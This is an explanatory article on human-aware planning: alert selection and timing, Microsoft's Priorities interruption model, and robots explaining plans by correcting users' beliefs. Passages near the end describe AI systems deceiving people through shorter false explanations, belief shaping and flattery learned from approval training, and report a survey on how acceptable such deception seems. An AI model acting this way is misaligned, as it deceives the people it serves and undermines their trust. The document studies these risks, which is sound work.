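# Human-aware planning for AI assistants: adapting what a system tells users to their beliefs and attention

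## What an assistant decides when it decides what to say

Human-aware planning is a branch of artificial intelligence concerned with systems that work alongside people. Planning means choosing a sequence of actions by predicting what each will lead to, and a human-aware planner predicts effects on people's beliefs and attention as well as on the physical world. It can therefore treat speaking like any other action, weighing the benefits against the drawbacks and choosing the best moment. *Planning Ahead with RSA* (Das, Duff and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. An operator oversees a swarm of firefighting drones with an AI assistant that receives every sensor reading. Drone 2 runs into dangerous wind, and shortly afterwards drone 3's battery is about to fail. The assistant can voice only one alert at a time, and while the operator listens to either one, she takes in less of everything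 else.

### Four decisions

The assistant has to decide whether to speak, when, which problem to raise, and how specifically to describe it. A human-aware assistant makes these decisions case by case, whereas conventional alarm systems follow a fixed rule of announcing every problem in full as soon as it arises.

Silence is sometimes the right choice even when the user lacks a relevant fact. In *Theory of Mind based Communication for Human Agent Cooperation*, Buehler and Weisswange (2020) simulated a person walking through a small grid of corridors towards a goal while an artificial agent watched and could tell her one fact per step. The simulation deducted 1 point for each of her moves and 1.5 for each message. In one run, the short route led through a closed door, but she did not know whether the door was open or closed. The agent stayed silent because she would see the door after her next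 step anyway, so a message would have had no benefit.

An assistant also decides when to speak, since even a relevant message can arrive at a useless moment. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they quickly dismissed alerts that popped up when they opened a patient's chart for some other purpose.

The assistant must also choose what to talk about. Das and colleagues call each monitored feature of the system, such as the battery level of drone 4, a property. A property becomes critical when its value enters a range that requires action, which for a battery might be 15 per cent or less. Several properties can be critical at once, and the assistant must pick one to raise first.

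The last decision is how much to say about it. "Drone 4 battery level is low at 10%" specifies the drone, the problem and the battery level. "Battery low" is underspecified because it could refer to several properties if there are several drones, and a beep could mean almost anything. The shorter alerts work only if the listener can infer what they leave out.

These decisions constrain one another because words take time to say. *Timing the Message* (Hsu, DeCastro and colleagues, 2026), a study of spoken warnings for drivers and pilots, assumes about 0.3 seconds per word. At that rate, its example of a clear warning during a motorway merge, "Ease off the gas, there's a car entering from your right", takes 3.3 seconds, during which a car at 110 kilometres an hour covers about 100 metres. "Slow down!" takes 0.6 seconds, but a driver who does not know the reason may brake too hard and cause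 a rear-end collision. The choice of wording therefore affects timing and which other messages have to wait.

### The user's beliefs, about the world and about the assistant

To choose well, the assistant needs a user model, which is an estimate of what the user believes, attends to, wants and will do. The core of this model is the user's belief state, the probabilities she gives to the possible states of the world. For example, she may think there is an 80 per cent chance that drone 3's battery is failing and a 20 per cent chance that it is fine. The assistant cannot observe these probabilities directly, so it has to estimate them from what she has seen and heard and how she has acted, and the estimate may be wrong.

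An operator's attention is what she is taking in at a given moment. People update their beliefs about what they attend to and keep their old beliefs about everything else. An operator who checked drone 3 a minute ago can be quite confident about its battery level even though her information is a minute old. An alert helps by directing her attention to something she has outdated beliefs about.

The operator also has beliefs about the assistant. Kambhampati (2020), in *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems*, distinguishes the AI system's model of the human's goals and capabilities from the human's model of the system's. The human's model of the system is part of her mental model, her picture of the task or the assistant, which may be wrong. An assistant may therefore need to correct the operator's beliefs about the task, for example by telling her that the wind has risen, or her beliefs about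 the assistant itself, by telling her that it is about to reroute drone 2 or that its wind sensor is unreliable above a certain height. Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, write that users need to learn, among other things, what an AI agent can do, what it is doing and what it is about to do. They warn that users who lack an accurate picture of this may over-rely on the agent and give it tasks it cannot complete.

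The two sorts of belief affect each other, because how much an alert changes the user's beliefs about the world depends on how far she trusts its source. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014), nurse scientists checked 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms from five intensive care units at one medical centre and found that 88.8 per cent were false. A nurse who has learned this about the monitors has good reason to doubt the next alarm, and she will doubt it just as much when it is true. Users also draw conclusions from silence. An operator who believes that her assistant announces every fault will take silence to mean that all is well. That inference is unsafe if the assistant leaves out whatever it estimates she already knows, so she needs to know about this policy as well as the alerts.

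### Why saying everything fails

The simplest objection to skipping this estimating and reporting everything is that it can overwhelm users, as alarms overwhelmed operators before the 1994 explosion at the Milford Haven oil refinery in Wales. As Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* recounts, a lightning strike upset the plant, and for hours alarms came in faster than one every two or three seconds. Several operators failed to notice liquid building up in a vessel, which eventually overfilled. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, the two operators on duty had 275 alarms to recognise, acknowledge and act on, or 25 a minute. Even if every alarm was accurate, they had no time to find the one that mattered. IChemE, the Institution of Chemical Engineers, describes an "alarm flood" as more alarms than an operator can manage, and gives more than ten in ten minutes as an example.

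Too many alerts can also do harm when time is not short, by making people less responsive to alerts in general. This is called alarm fatigue. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analysed three and a half years of electronic health records from 112 primary care clinicians at a network of clinics in and around New York City. The software had shown them about 1.27 million reminders, such as to give a vaccine or order a diabetes test. The median clinician accepted 19 per cent. Each additional reminder per patient visit was associated with a 30 per cent drop in the likelihood of acceptance. This drop compounds in the statistical model, so two extra reminders per visit go with roughly half the acceptance rate. Acceptance was also 10 per cent lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders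 that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year.

Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept reminders, so general busyness does not explain the pattern. They also found no general decline in acceptance as reminders became familiar. Of six new reminders, only one for flu vaccines started with high acceptance and then declined, probably because patients who came in late in the season had already had the injection. However, an earlier study that they cite found that responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50 to about 35 per cent over 36 weeks. The pattern Ancker and colleagues found is consistent with people learning that much of what the system shows them is not new.

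The study compared clinicians with one another and did not vary the number of reminders experimentally, so clinicians who got many reminders may simply have had sicker patients. One result also points the other way, since clinicians who received more drug-safety alerts per visit accepted more reminders. Many refusals were medically correct, so a higher acceptance rate would not necessarily mean better care. The study does offer some support for keeping a user model, even a crude one. When clinicians had dismissed a reminder the first time, they dismissed its later repeats 88 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent when they had accepted the first. Software that remembered the first answer could have predicted many of the later ones. It is harder to say whether the software should then have withheld the repeats, because some of those dismissals may have been mistakes.

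### Which alert comes first

In the drone example, suppose the operator gives a probability of 0.8 to the battery fault on drone 3, perhaps because she saw the level falling, and only 0.1 to the dangerous wind around drone 2. Suppose also that both dangers are real and that naming one makes her certain of it. Das and colleagues score a message by adding up the probabilities the user gives to the true value of each critical property. Before any alert, the score is 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9. Naming the battery fault raises it to 1.1, a gain of 0.2. Naming the wind raises it to 1.8, a gain of 0.9, so the assistant should mention the wind first.

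This score treats all critical properties as equally important. If missing the battery fault would be ten times as harmful as missing the wind, the assistant should multiply the battery's gain by ten. The battery's gain is then 2.0 and the wind's is still 0.9, so the battery now ranks first. The two gains are equal when missing the battery fault is 4.5 times as harmful.

An assistant can choose the wrong alert if its model of the user is wrong. Suppose the battery fault is three times as serious as the wind. The assistant assumes the operator has seen the battery level falling and already gives the fault a probability of 0.8. It computes a gain of 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 from naming the fault, against 0.9 for the wind, and announces the wind. But if the operator had not seen the level falling and gives the fault only 0.3, the true gain from naming it is 3 × 0.7 = 2.1, so the assistant should have announced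 the fault.

Her beliefs also affect how long each message needs to be. Since she half expects trouble with drone 3, "battery low" may be enough, but the wind warning has to name the drone. In *Must AI Spell It Out?*, Das, Demberg and Feit (2026) used spoken drone alerts that averaged 2.8 seconds when fully specified and 1.7 seconds when underspecified. Shortening one alert leaves about a second more for the next, and planning several messages ahead is a way to account for this.

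### What counts as a good message

The first calculation rewarded accurate beliefs. The second moved towards rewarding good task outcomes, but only by assuming that the operator's chance of missing the fault equals her doubt about it, which may not be true. An operator who is 80 per cent sure that a battery is failing will probably land the drone without an alert, in which case the alert improves her beliefs and changes nothing else. Designers can also aim for the user's approval, which is by far the easiest of the three to measure because they can ask the user.

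These aims can conflict. In another of Buehler and Weisswange's scenarios, the walker is wrong about where the goal is and doesn't know whether the door on the short route is open. If the agent corrects her about the goal at once, it is rational for her to go and check the door, which is closed, and she ends up worse off than if the agent had not corrected her. An agent built to maximise accurate beliefs would correct her, and one built to maximise the outcome would not. Telling her about the door as well would avoid the problem, so the conflict arises partly because the agent can share only one fact per step and is penalised for each message. Assistants in time-critical work face the same kind of limits.

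If an assistant chooses what to say only by its outcome, a false statement can score well too, so designers have to add honesty as a separate constraint. Kambhampati gives the example of a personal assistant that tells its user white lies to get them to eat healthily. Buehler and Weisswange note that their agent could do something similar if its designers allowed it to send messages that contradict its own information, and that this could damage trust.

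Users can approve of a useful assistant even when it doesn't make their beliefs more accurate. In the 2026 drone experiment, Das and colleagues found that people caught more problems when the assistant chose its alerts selectively than when it reported everything in full. They also rated the selective assistant helpful more often, but their beliefs about the scene afterwards were no more accurate overall. That assistant earned its approval by helping people catch problems, but a user may equally approve of one that never interrupts her with bad news, so an assistant trained on approval can learn to flatter.

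## Microsoft's Priorities: when an email alert is worth the interruption

An email alert helps if the message is urgent but does harm if it breaks the user's concentration. Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (1999) proposed in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* that a computer estimate both effects and alert the user only when the benefit outweighs the harm. They built the idea into Priorities, a family of prototypes that worked with Microsoft's Outlook email program. This work is the origin of the cost-benefit approach to alerts, and people who design AI agents still build on it. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theory of AI systems that act on their own initiative, describes this line of work as the closest earlier formulation of the interruption problem.

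### Estimating what the user is doing

How disruptive an interruption is depends on what the user is doing, which the computer can only estimate. The 1999 model assigns a probability to each of about a dozen states of attention, including focused writing, browsing documents, casual conversation and travel.

A Bayesian network calculates these probabilities. It is a diagram of uncertain quantities, with an arrow wherever one influences another and numbers for the strength of each influence. Here the user's calendar, the time of day and any approaching deadlines affect what she is likely to be doing. The computer also monitors sound in her office, which may reveal a conversation, and her desktop activity, such as which program she has open and how she is using the mouse and keyboard. From these clues it infers the state that probably produced them.

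Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose the user's calendar is empty and she is equally likely to be browsing or focused on writing. The computer detects steady typing, which happens 60 per cent of the time when she is focused and 40 per cent when she is browsing. The probability that she is focused is now 0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.6. She has also stayed in one window for ten minutes, which happens 80 per cent of the time when she is focused and 30 per cent when she is browsing. If the two clues are independent given her state, the probability rises to 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.12) = 0.8. A fuller version of the network also links each moment to the next, so earlier evidence still affects the estimate.

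### Calculating the value of an alert

The expected cost of alerting, or ECA, is the cost of interrupting the user in each state, weighted by the probability of that state:

ECA = sum over states of (probability of the state × cost of this alert in that state)

How much an alert disrupts the user also depends on its form. A box that covers her work until she closes it is more disruptive than one that appears briefly and vanishes.

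Delay has a cost as well. In its general form, this is the difference between the expected value of the best action the user could take now and the best she could take later. Someone who hears late about a competitive bid, for example, may have lost the chance to respond. But to calculate this for every email, the computer would have to know what actions each one calls for. Horvitz and colleagues simplify by sorting messages into classes of urgency, each with a fixed loss per minute of delay. The expected criticality, EC, is the average loss rate given the computer's uncertainty about the class:

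EC = sum over classes of (probability of the class × loss per minute in that class)

The benefit of an alert then depends on how much sooner it gets the message read. If the user checks her email every 30 minutes and last did so 10 minutes before the message arrived, an immediate alert saves 20 minutes. The full model averages over the possible times of her next check. The expected value of transmitting an alert, EVTA, and its net value, NEVA, are:

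EVTA = EC × minutes of delay saved

NEVA = EVTA − ECA

The computer should send the alert when NEVA is positive.

Suppose a message has a 0.3 probability of being urgent, in which case each minute of delay loses 1 unit of value. Otherwise it is normal, and each minute loses 0.05. Its expected criticality is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.335 per minute. If the user wouldn't otherwise look for 20 minutes, the alert is worth 6.7. Interrupting her loses 10 units if she is focused and 1 if she is browsing. If the probability that she is focused is 0.6, the expected loss from interrupting her is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 6.4, so the computer should alert her. At 0.8, the loss is 8.2, so it should wait. The decision changes at about 0.63, so a small error in the 0.6 estimate could reverse it.

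If the computer waits and she clearly switches to browsing five minutes later, it can still send an alert that saves 15 minutes and is worth 5.0, and the cost of interrupting her is now only 1. The computer can also combine several messages in one alert, which adds their values together but interrupts her only once, with a slightly more complex alert. Two messages like this one would be worth 13.4 together, enough to justify interrupting her even at a 0.8 probability of focus if the cost of the combined alert is little more than that of a single one. Horvitz and colleagues warn that this sum may be too high when successive messages cover the same subject.

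### How well the estimates held up

Priorities learned to recognise urgent email using examples that people had sorted by hand. It used a support vector machine, a method that looks for the boundary separating two groups of examples by the widest margin. It then converted the result into a probability that the email was urgent. Useful clues included whether the sender was a person or a mailing list, whether the user had replied to that person before, and phrases such as "as soon as possible".

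The researchers trained the classifier on about 1,500 messages, split roughly evenly between high and low priority. They tested it on 250 high-priority and 250 low-priority messages a user had selected from a large inbox, and reported that it separated the two groups effectively. In another test, one of the researchers scored the urgency of 200 messages from 1 to 100. His scores correlated at 0.9 with the expected criticality the computer had calculated.

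This is weak evidence for the system as a whole. The 200 scores came from one person, who had helped design the system. The test messages were selected by hand, so they may include fewer ambiguous cases than a normal inbox. A high correlation also doesn't show that the numbers are on the right scale. If the computer doubled every estimate of criticality, the correlation would still be 0.9, but the alert in the example would be worth 13.4 and interrupt the user even when she was probably focused.

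These tests concerned only the urgency of messages. Microsoft had distributed an early version of Priorities widely among its staff, but a separate testbed, Priorities-Attend, made decisions by net value. The paper reports no user trial of those decisions, so it does not show that they made people better off.

The same group later tried to measure the cost of interruption. For *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption* (2003), Horvitz and Apacible recorded five hours of office work by each of two people, who then watched the video and marked when an interruption would have had a low, medium or high cost. For each level, users of the tool could state how many dollars they would pay to avoid a given kind of interruption. A model that used computer activity, calendars, sound and video predicted the level correctly 73 per cent of the time for one person and 64 per cent for the other. Always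 guessing the person's most common level would have been correct 53 and 37 per cent of the time.

The models may do worse on a new day than they did in these tests. The researchers cut the recordings into two-second slices and assigned them at random to training and testing, so many test slices came from moments right next to training slices. When the researchers tested each person's model on the other person, accuracy fell to 28 and 32 per cent, worse than always guessing the most common level.

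A system may therefore need training data from each user, and collecting it uses some of the attention the system is meant to protect. Horvitz, Koch and Apacible (2004), in *BusyBody*, used a pop-up window to ask people now and then whether they were busy. The resulting models were 70 to 87 per cent accurate for four participants, who found the questions somewhat annoying. Setting the costs and benefits is still a problem for designers. *Time and Space* (2026), a design for how personal AI agents store and use information, sends a reminder only if its expected value exceeds the cost of interrupting, but leaves others to specify both quantities.

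### Waiting for a free moment

A user who is busy now may be free in a minute, so bounded deferral holds an alert until she is free or a deadline passes, whichever comes first. Horvitz, Kadie and colleagues described the method in *Models of Attention in Computing and Communication* (2003), as part of their work on the Notification Platform, a successor to Priorities.

A short delay may be enough to keep an alert from interrupting someone who is busy. In *Balancing Awareness and Interruption*, Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani (2005) examined 4,803 busy periods among 113 Microsoft employees over three working days. The employees had defined "busy" themselves, with rules based on computer activity and nearby conversation. The periods lasted 43 seconds on average, and the great majority ended within one or two minutes. The researchers also used a week of email and the busy periods of two people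 to calculate the effect of deferring alerts. With a maximum delay of four minutes, alerts arriving at busy times would have fallen from 20 to 4 for one person and from 80 to 0 for the other.

These were calculations from logs, and neither person experienced the delayed alerts. The busy periods were also so short that people may not have been free when they ended. Someone who switches windows for a few seconds may count as free under her own rules while still thinking about her work.

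The best deadline depends on how quickly the message loses value and how soon the user is likely to be free. Achloptas and Horvitz, in *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*, calculate the expected cost of a deadline t as follows:

W(t) = g(t) × (c + f(t)) + the expected loss from delay if she becomes free before t

Here g(t) is the probability that she is still busy at time t, c is the cost of interrupting her while she is busy, and f(t) is the loss from delaying the message until t. They assume that the cost of an alert is zero once she is free. If she has a constant chance λ per minute of becoming free, the benefit of waiting another minute is about λ × c, the chance of avoiding the interruption multiplied by its cost. Waiting a little longer is worthwhile as long as f(t) grows by less than that per minute.

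Suppose she will be busy for another five minutes on average, so λ is 0.2, and the loss from interrupting her is 10. The threshold is then 2 per minute. Delaying the email in the earlier example loses only 0.335 per minute, so the computer should hold it until she is free. A deadline becomes useful when the loss speeds up. Delaying a message about a meeting might lose almost nothing until ten minutes before the start, and then 4 per minute until the meeting begins. Waiting for her to become free during those ten minutes would lose about 17 on average, whereas interrupting her as they begin would lose 10. The deadline should therefore be ten minutes before the meeting.

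This changes the answer to the first example, where the computer alerted the user at a 0.6 probability that she was focused. That calculation assumed that without an alert, she would next check her email in 20 minutes. If the system will instead deliver the message when she is free, in about five minutes, an immediate alert saves only those five minutes. It is then worth about 1.7, far less than its cost of 6.4. The 1999 paper had already suggested that the expected delay could be the time until the user is free.

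*Oasis* (Iqbal and Bailey, 2010) later tested deferral with live notifications, sent to 16 students who spent about two hours programming or drawing diagrams. The system either delivered a notification immediately or waited for a breakpoint, the moment between finishing one action and starting the next. Waiting delayed notifications by about 90 seconds on average, but it reduced self-reported frustration by 20 per cent and the time people took to acknowledge a notification by 25 per cent. Participants were willing to wait for general news until they had finished a task, but wanted notifications about the task itself sooner, because a tip that came after they had moved on would draw them back to it.

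*People's Interruptibility in-the-wild* (Tsubouchi and Okoshi, 2017) reports a much larger trial in the Yahoo! JAPAN phone app, with 687,840 users over 21 days. Waiting for a breakpoint delayed notifications by about four minutes on average, cut users' response time by 49.7 per cent and increased clicks. However, the model learned to treat a moment as a good one if the user clicked within ten seconds, and one of the strongest signs was that a phone lying still had just been tilted. A person who has just picked up her phone will probably respond quickly whether or not the notification interrupts something important. The trial is therefore good evidence that timing affects responses, but weaker evidence that deferral protects people's attention.

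### What the rule leaves out

Priorities estimates what the user is attending to, but not what she already knows. Suppose a colleague sends the email in the example and then phones to tell her what it says. Priorities would still rate the email as urgent because of its wording and sender, so it would still value an alert at 6.7, even though the alert would tell her nothing new. A model of her beliefs could correct this. If there were an 80 per cent chance that she already knew the contents, the alert would be worth 20 per cent of 6.7, or about 1.3.

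Some of the group's other work modelled more of the user's mind. In *The Lumière Project*, Horvitz, Breese and colleagues (1998) describe a prototype that inferred what help people needed with Microsoft Excel, partly from estimates of their skill. It looked for signs of difficulty such as searching through several menus, undoing an action or suddenly pausing. When the probability that the user wanted help passed a threshold she could adjust, a small window offered advice. If she ignored it, the window displayed a brief apology and disappeared.

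The researchers had prepared for this by having human experts watch Excel users' screens from another room and type advice, which the users believed came from an experimental help system. The experts were often unsure what a user was trying to do. When they guessed wrong, users often took the advice seriously and began experimenting with the features it mentioned. The experts took this as confirmation and gave more advice of the same kind. A mistaken user model can change the user's behaviour in a way that makes the model look correct. Designers of AI coding tools face a similar risk when they decide which unrequested suggestions to show.

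Lumière became the basis for the Office Assistant in Microsoft Office 97, but Microsoft left out the part that decided when to offer help automatically. The Office Assistant used Lumière's inferences only when someone asked for help, and it kept no lasting profile of the user's skills.

Vista, an earlier system described in the Lumière paper, came closer than Priorities to modelling users' beliefs. It modelled how flight engineers at NASA's Mission Control Center would interpret the evidence in front of them, and used this alongside a model of expert judgement to select the most valuable information to display. Priorities has no comparable model of how the user interprets what she has seen.

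The 1999 rule also does not choose an alert's wording. The Notification Platform went further by comparing devices, display sizes and sounds. It accounted for information lost on a small screen and for the chance that the user would miss the alert. It could choose between a silent thumbnail and a large window with a chime, but it did not decide which facts a sentence should include or leave for the user to infer. The 1999 rule judges each alert, or bundle of alerts, by its immediate net value, so it cannot hold back a minor alert because a more serious one is likely to follow. Doing that would require planning over a sequence of alerts.

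## Explaining a robot's plan by correcting the user's picture of it

A robot's plan can look wrong to someone who lacks a single fact about the task. Priorities could not have supplied that fact, because it had no model of what its user believed. In model reconciliation, which Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, a robot uses such a model to explain its plan by correcting the user's beliefs that make the plan look wrong. Most earlier planning systems justified a plan in terms of their own model, which the paper calls a soliloquy. That may suit an engineer debugging the system, but other users often have different assumptions about what the robot can do and what it needs.

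### The step the user did not expect

The paper's example is Fetch, a mobile robot with an arm and a torso that it can raise and lower. Fetch has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. To carry a block from one place to another, Fetch plans to pick up the block, tuck its arm, move, and put the block down. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso, so the plan needs no separate crouching action.

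The user doesn't know any of this. She expects three actions, and the tuck looks like a waste of time. The robot can fix this by telling her that it can't move unless its arm is tucked. She can then see that her three-action plan is impossible, and she can't think of anything shorter than the robot's four actions. She still doesn't know that the torso matters, but she can see that the plan is a good one without knowing that.

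### Searching through possible corrections

In this method, a model of a task consists of the starting situation, the goal and the available actions. Each action has a cost, some preconditions that must hold before the robot can do it, and some effects. The robot plans with its own model, R, and the user judges the plan with her mental model, H. Let C(π, M) be the cost of plan π in model M, and C*(M) the cost of the cheapest plan that reaches the goal in that model. A plan that cannot work in a model has infinite cost there. The robot's plan is optimal in its own model but looks wrong to the user:

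C(π, R) = C*(R), but C(π, H) > C*(H)

An explanation is a set of edits, E, to the user's model. It is complete if the plan is optimal in the corrected model:

C(π, H + E) = C*(H + E)

If every action counts equally, Fetch's plan takes four actions in both models, but the shortest plan in the user's model takes three. Adding the precondition about the arm to the user's model raises that minimum to four, so the explanation is complete.

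To find the edits, the robot breaks both models into short statements, such as "moving requires a tucked arm" or "the block starts at location 1". Each edit to the user's model either adds a statement found only in the robot's model or removes one found only in the user's. The search tries single edits, then pairs, and so on. A planner finds an optimal plan for each corrected model, and the search stops when the robot's plan is as good as that one. Because the search tries smaller sets of edits first, it finds a shortest complete explanation.

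The search can be slow because every set of edits creates a new planning problem, and ten differences between the models allow 1,024 sets of edits. In one block-stacking problem, the search took 18 seconds when the models differed in three ways and nearly two hours when they differed in ten. Chakraborti and colleagues tried a version with simpler checks, such as whether each action in the plan makes a later one possible, but this version does not guarantee that the explanation is complete.

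The method assumes that the robot already has an exact copy of the user's mental model, which a real robot would have to infer. It also assumes that the user plans as well as the robot. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) points out that people have much less computing power than a planner, so someone with a fully accurate model may still not see why a plan is best. That person may need a comparison with the plan they had in mind more than they need further facts.

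### How much to correct

The easiest explanation to compute is a full model patch, which lists every difference between the two models. For Fetch there are three: moving requires a tucked arm, moving requires a lowered torso, and tucking the arm lowers the torso. With more complicated models the list can be very long, and most of it may be irrelevant to the plan.

A plan patch lists only the differences that concern actions in the plan. For Fetch, it is no shorter than the full list, because all three differences concern moving or tucking. It can also fail to convince the user. If she expects a robot to take a lift that is too small for it, and the robot plans to use a ramp, a plan patch may correct her beliefs about the ramp without mentioning the lift.

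A minimally complete explanation is the shortest one that makes the plan optimal in the user's corrected model. For Fetch, it is the single edit about the arm. This explanation can stop working when the user learns more, even if what she learns is true. For example, she may later find out that the robot must lower its torso before it moves. If she still doesn't know that tucking the arm lowers the torso, she will expect a separate crouching step, and the plan will look impossible to her without one.

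A minimally monotonic explanation prevents this. It is the shortest explanation that keeps the plan optimal whatever further true corrections she receives. For Fetch, the explanation is that moving requires a lowered torso and that tucking the arm lowers the torso. If she later learns that the arm must be tucked as well, the plan still makes sense. The search for it starts from the robot's model and looks for the largest set of differences that the robot can leave uncorrected.

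| Explanation | Edits for Fetch | Always makes the plan look optimal? | Always survives later true corrections? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan patch | 3 | No | No |
| Full model patch | 3 | Yes | Yes, since none remain |
| Minimally complete | 1 | Yes | No |
| Minimally monotonic | 2 | Yes | Yes |

Minimal explanations leave out more in some tasks than in others. In block-stacking problems with ten differences between the robot's model and the user's, Chakraborti and colleagues found minimally complete explanations of two or three edits and minimally monotonic ones of three to five. In delivery problems with five differences, both kinds needed four or five edits, so they left out little. The monotonic search was also much slower on some tasks. It took 34 to 63 minutes on planetary rover problems, compared with less than two minutes for a minimally complete explanation. The extra time is easier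 to justify for a robot that will work with the same person for months than for one explaining a single plan.

Later work has applied the idea to other questions. Sarwar (2025), in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, uses model reconciliation to explain why a task has no solution. *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025) is about finding the fewest actions a robot has to announce before the user's picture of the plan is close enough to the real one.

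### Doing what the user expects

A robot can avoid some explanations by acting as the user expects, which researchers call explicable behaviour. This isn't always possible. For example, the Fetch robot can't safely move with its arm out, even if that looks natural to the user. When the robot can act as expected, doing so may be less efficient.

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, let the robot choose its plan and its explanation together. The plan has to look optimal to the user after the explanation. Among the plans that meet this condition, the robot picks the one that minimises:

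number of edits + α × (cost of the plan − cost of the robot's best plan)

The designer sets α, the number of edits the robot will make to save one unit of cost. A robot with a high α does what is best by its own model and explains itself, while a robot with a low α does what the user expects.

In one demonstration, a robot has to take a photograph inside a damaged building, and its commander outside has an old floor plan. Rubble blocks the route she expects. A collapsed wall has opened a shortcut, but to justify taking it, the robot has to tell her about two new openings and one blockage. It could instead clear the rubble from another corridor and go that way, which takes more work, but then it only has to tell her about the blockage.

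In the same group's experiment with human participants, the robot's optimal plans cost 5.5 on average and needed 2.5 edits, compromise plans cost 8.5 and needed one, and fully explicable plans cost 16 and needed none. If these were three options for a single task, their scores would be 2.5, 1 + 3α and 10.5α. The robot should then do what the user expects if α is below about 0.13, compromise if α is between 0.13 and 0.5, and take its optimal plan with a full explanation if α is above 0.5.

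This formula covers only the robot's costs. It leaves out the user's effort in understanding the edits and the value of what she learns from them. If the robot clears the corridor, the commander never hears about the collapsed wall, which she might want to know about before sending in a second team.

### What people made of the explanations

The group tested these explanations on people a year later. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018), which has the same main title as the original paper, describes two experiments set in a damaged building.

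In the first study, 22 participants played the robot and explained 12 routes to a teammate with an outdated map by marking corrections on it. Twelve participants had to show that each route worked and was the best available, and they mostly marked every difference between the maps. The other ten also had to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations were minimally complete. So people can give such explanations when asked to be brief, but they didn't by default. The maps had few differences and there was no time limit, so marking everything was easy. Participants were more confident that corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient, and some added notes about why other routes were worse.

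In the second experiment, 27 people played the commander. Each saw 12 maps with a route chosen by the robot and judged whether the route was optimal or merely workable. They gained 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one and lost 5 for asking to see an explanation. They could also pass. The researchers threatened a 400-point penalty for accepting an impossible route, although none of the routes were impossible, and paid a bonus of up to $10 for high scores. When the robot showed its own optimal route, people who asked for an explanation received a minimally complete explanation, a full model patch or a plan patch, at random.

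The great majority of judgements after an explanation were correct. Most participants found the explanations helpful and easy to understand, and most said they trusted the robot more.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. After a minimally complete explanation or a full patch, the correct answer was always "optimal", so a participant who assumed that the robot was right would have scored as well as one who checked the map. The plan patches are a better test, because on some maps they showed only that the route worked, and participants still usually answered correctly. But no group was simply told that the route was the best one, so the experiment can't show how much the corrections helped. The growth in trust is also hard to interpret, because the robot never proposed a route that failed.

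Participants asked for explanations much less often when the robot took the route they expected, but even then they asked for one about a third of the time. The penalty for an explanation was small compared with that for a wrong answer, and finding the shortest route on a map takes some effort even when the map is accurate. Some people asked much more readily than others, which suggests that a robot should adjust α to each user. The paper's figures on this need some caution because it counts 447 cases, whereas 27 people with 12 maps each make only 324.

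### When the robot is wrong

In the original method, every edit brings the user's model closer to the robot's. If the robot's model is wrong, a successful explanation passes the error on to the user. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) proposes that the person and the robot correct each other's models, since neither is likely to start with a complete model of the task.

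*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind, built for a robot arm on a wheelchair. When the user asks why the robot can't do something, a language model looks for the mismatch between her beliefs and the robot's model. It checks whether the robot can recognise that type of object, whether it has located one nearby, and whether a precondition of the action is unmet. The robot doesn't need a full model of the user's beliefs, because her question reveals the relevant one.

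If the robot then explains that it can't open a drawer because the drawer is already open, she can reply that it is closed, and the system changes the robot's record. If she mentions a cup that the robot hasn't detected, the system looks for it in the camera image and may suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view. If it still can't find the cup, it accepts what she said and adds the cup to the robot's model. This lets her correct the robot's perception errors, but her own errors can also enter its model.

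### Shorter explanations that are false

The 2017 algorithm considers only edits that agree with the robot's model. Chakraborti and colleagues note that without this rule, the planner could deceive the user. Some false explanations would be shorter than any true one, so a search for the shortest would choose them.

*Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2018) gives an example with two rescuers in a building after an earthquake. One is taking a long route to avoid several piles of rubble. Her teammate, who has the original floor plan, asks why she doesn't use the door on the left. A true explanation has to mention every pile. The lie that the door is blocked would also be a complete explanation, and it would require only one change to her teammate's picture of the building.

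That is a white lie, told to justify what the speaker is doing, whereas belief shaping changes what the listener does. In another scenario, a rescuer reports that an area is clear when it isn't, so that her teammate will search elsewhere and they divide up the building without discussing it. In a third, she says nothing but blocks her teammate's path, so the teammate has to take a longer route and unlock a door that the rescuer has no key for. The rescuer can then go through it.

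In an online study, 147 people considered these scenarios. Of these, 49 imagined misleading a human teammate, 50 judged a robot that misled a human, and 48 imagined misleading a robot. All rated how strongly they agreed that the behaviour was fine.

Respondents in all three groups were divided on belief shaping, with few people in between, and their opinions hardly changed when the researchers added that the teammate would probably find out. They were more willing to accept the white lie, and about 60 per cent approved of telling it to a robot. If the teammate would find out, they still approved of the lie only when the teammate was a robot. They were divided on blocking the path when the teammate was human, but 60 per cent approved of doing it to a robot.

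People apparently cared more about who was being misled than about who was misleading them. Across all the scenarios, responses were almost the same whether a human or a robot misled a person, but they were about ten percentage points more favourable when a robot was misled.

People would probably accept less deception from a real robot than the survey suggests. Respondents were told that the untruth improved the team's performance or made the explanation more effective, but a real robot could only predict this. They were also asked whether it was fine to mislead someone, but never whether they would accept being misled themselves.

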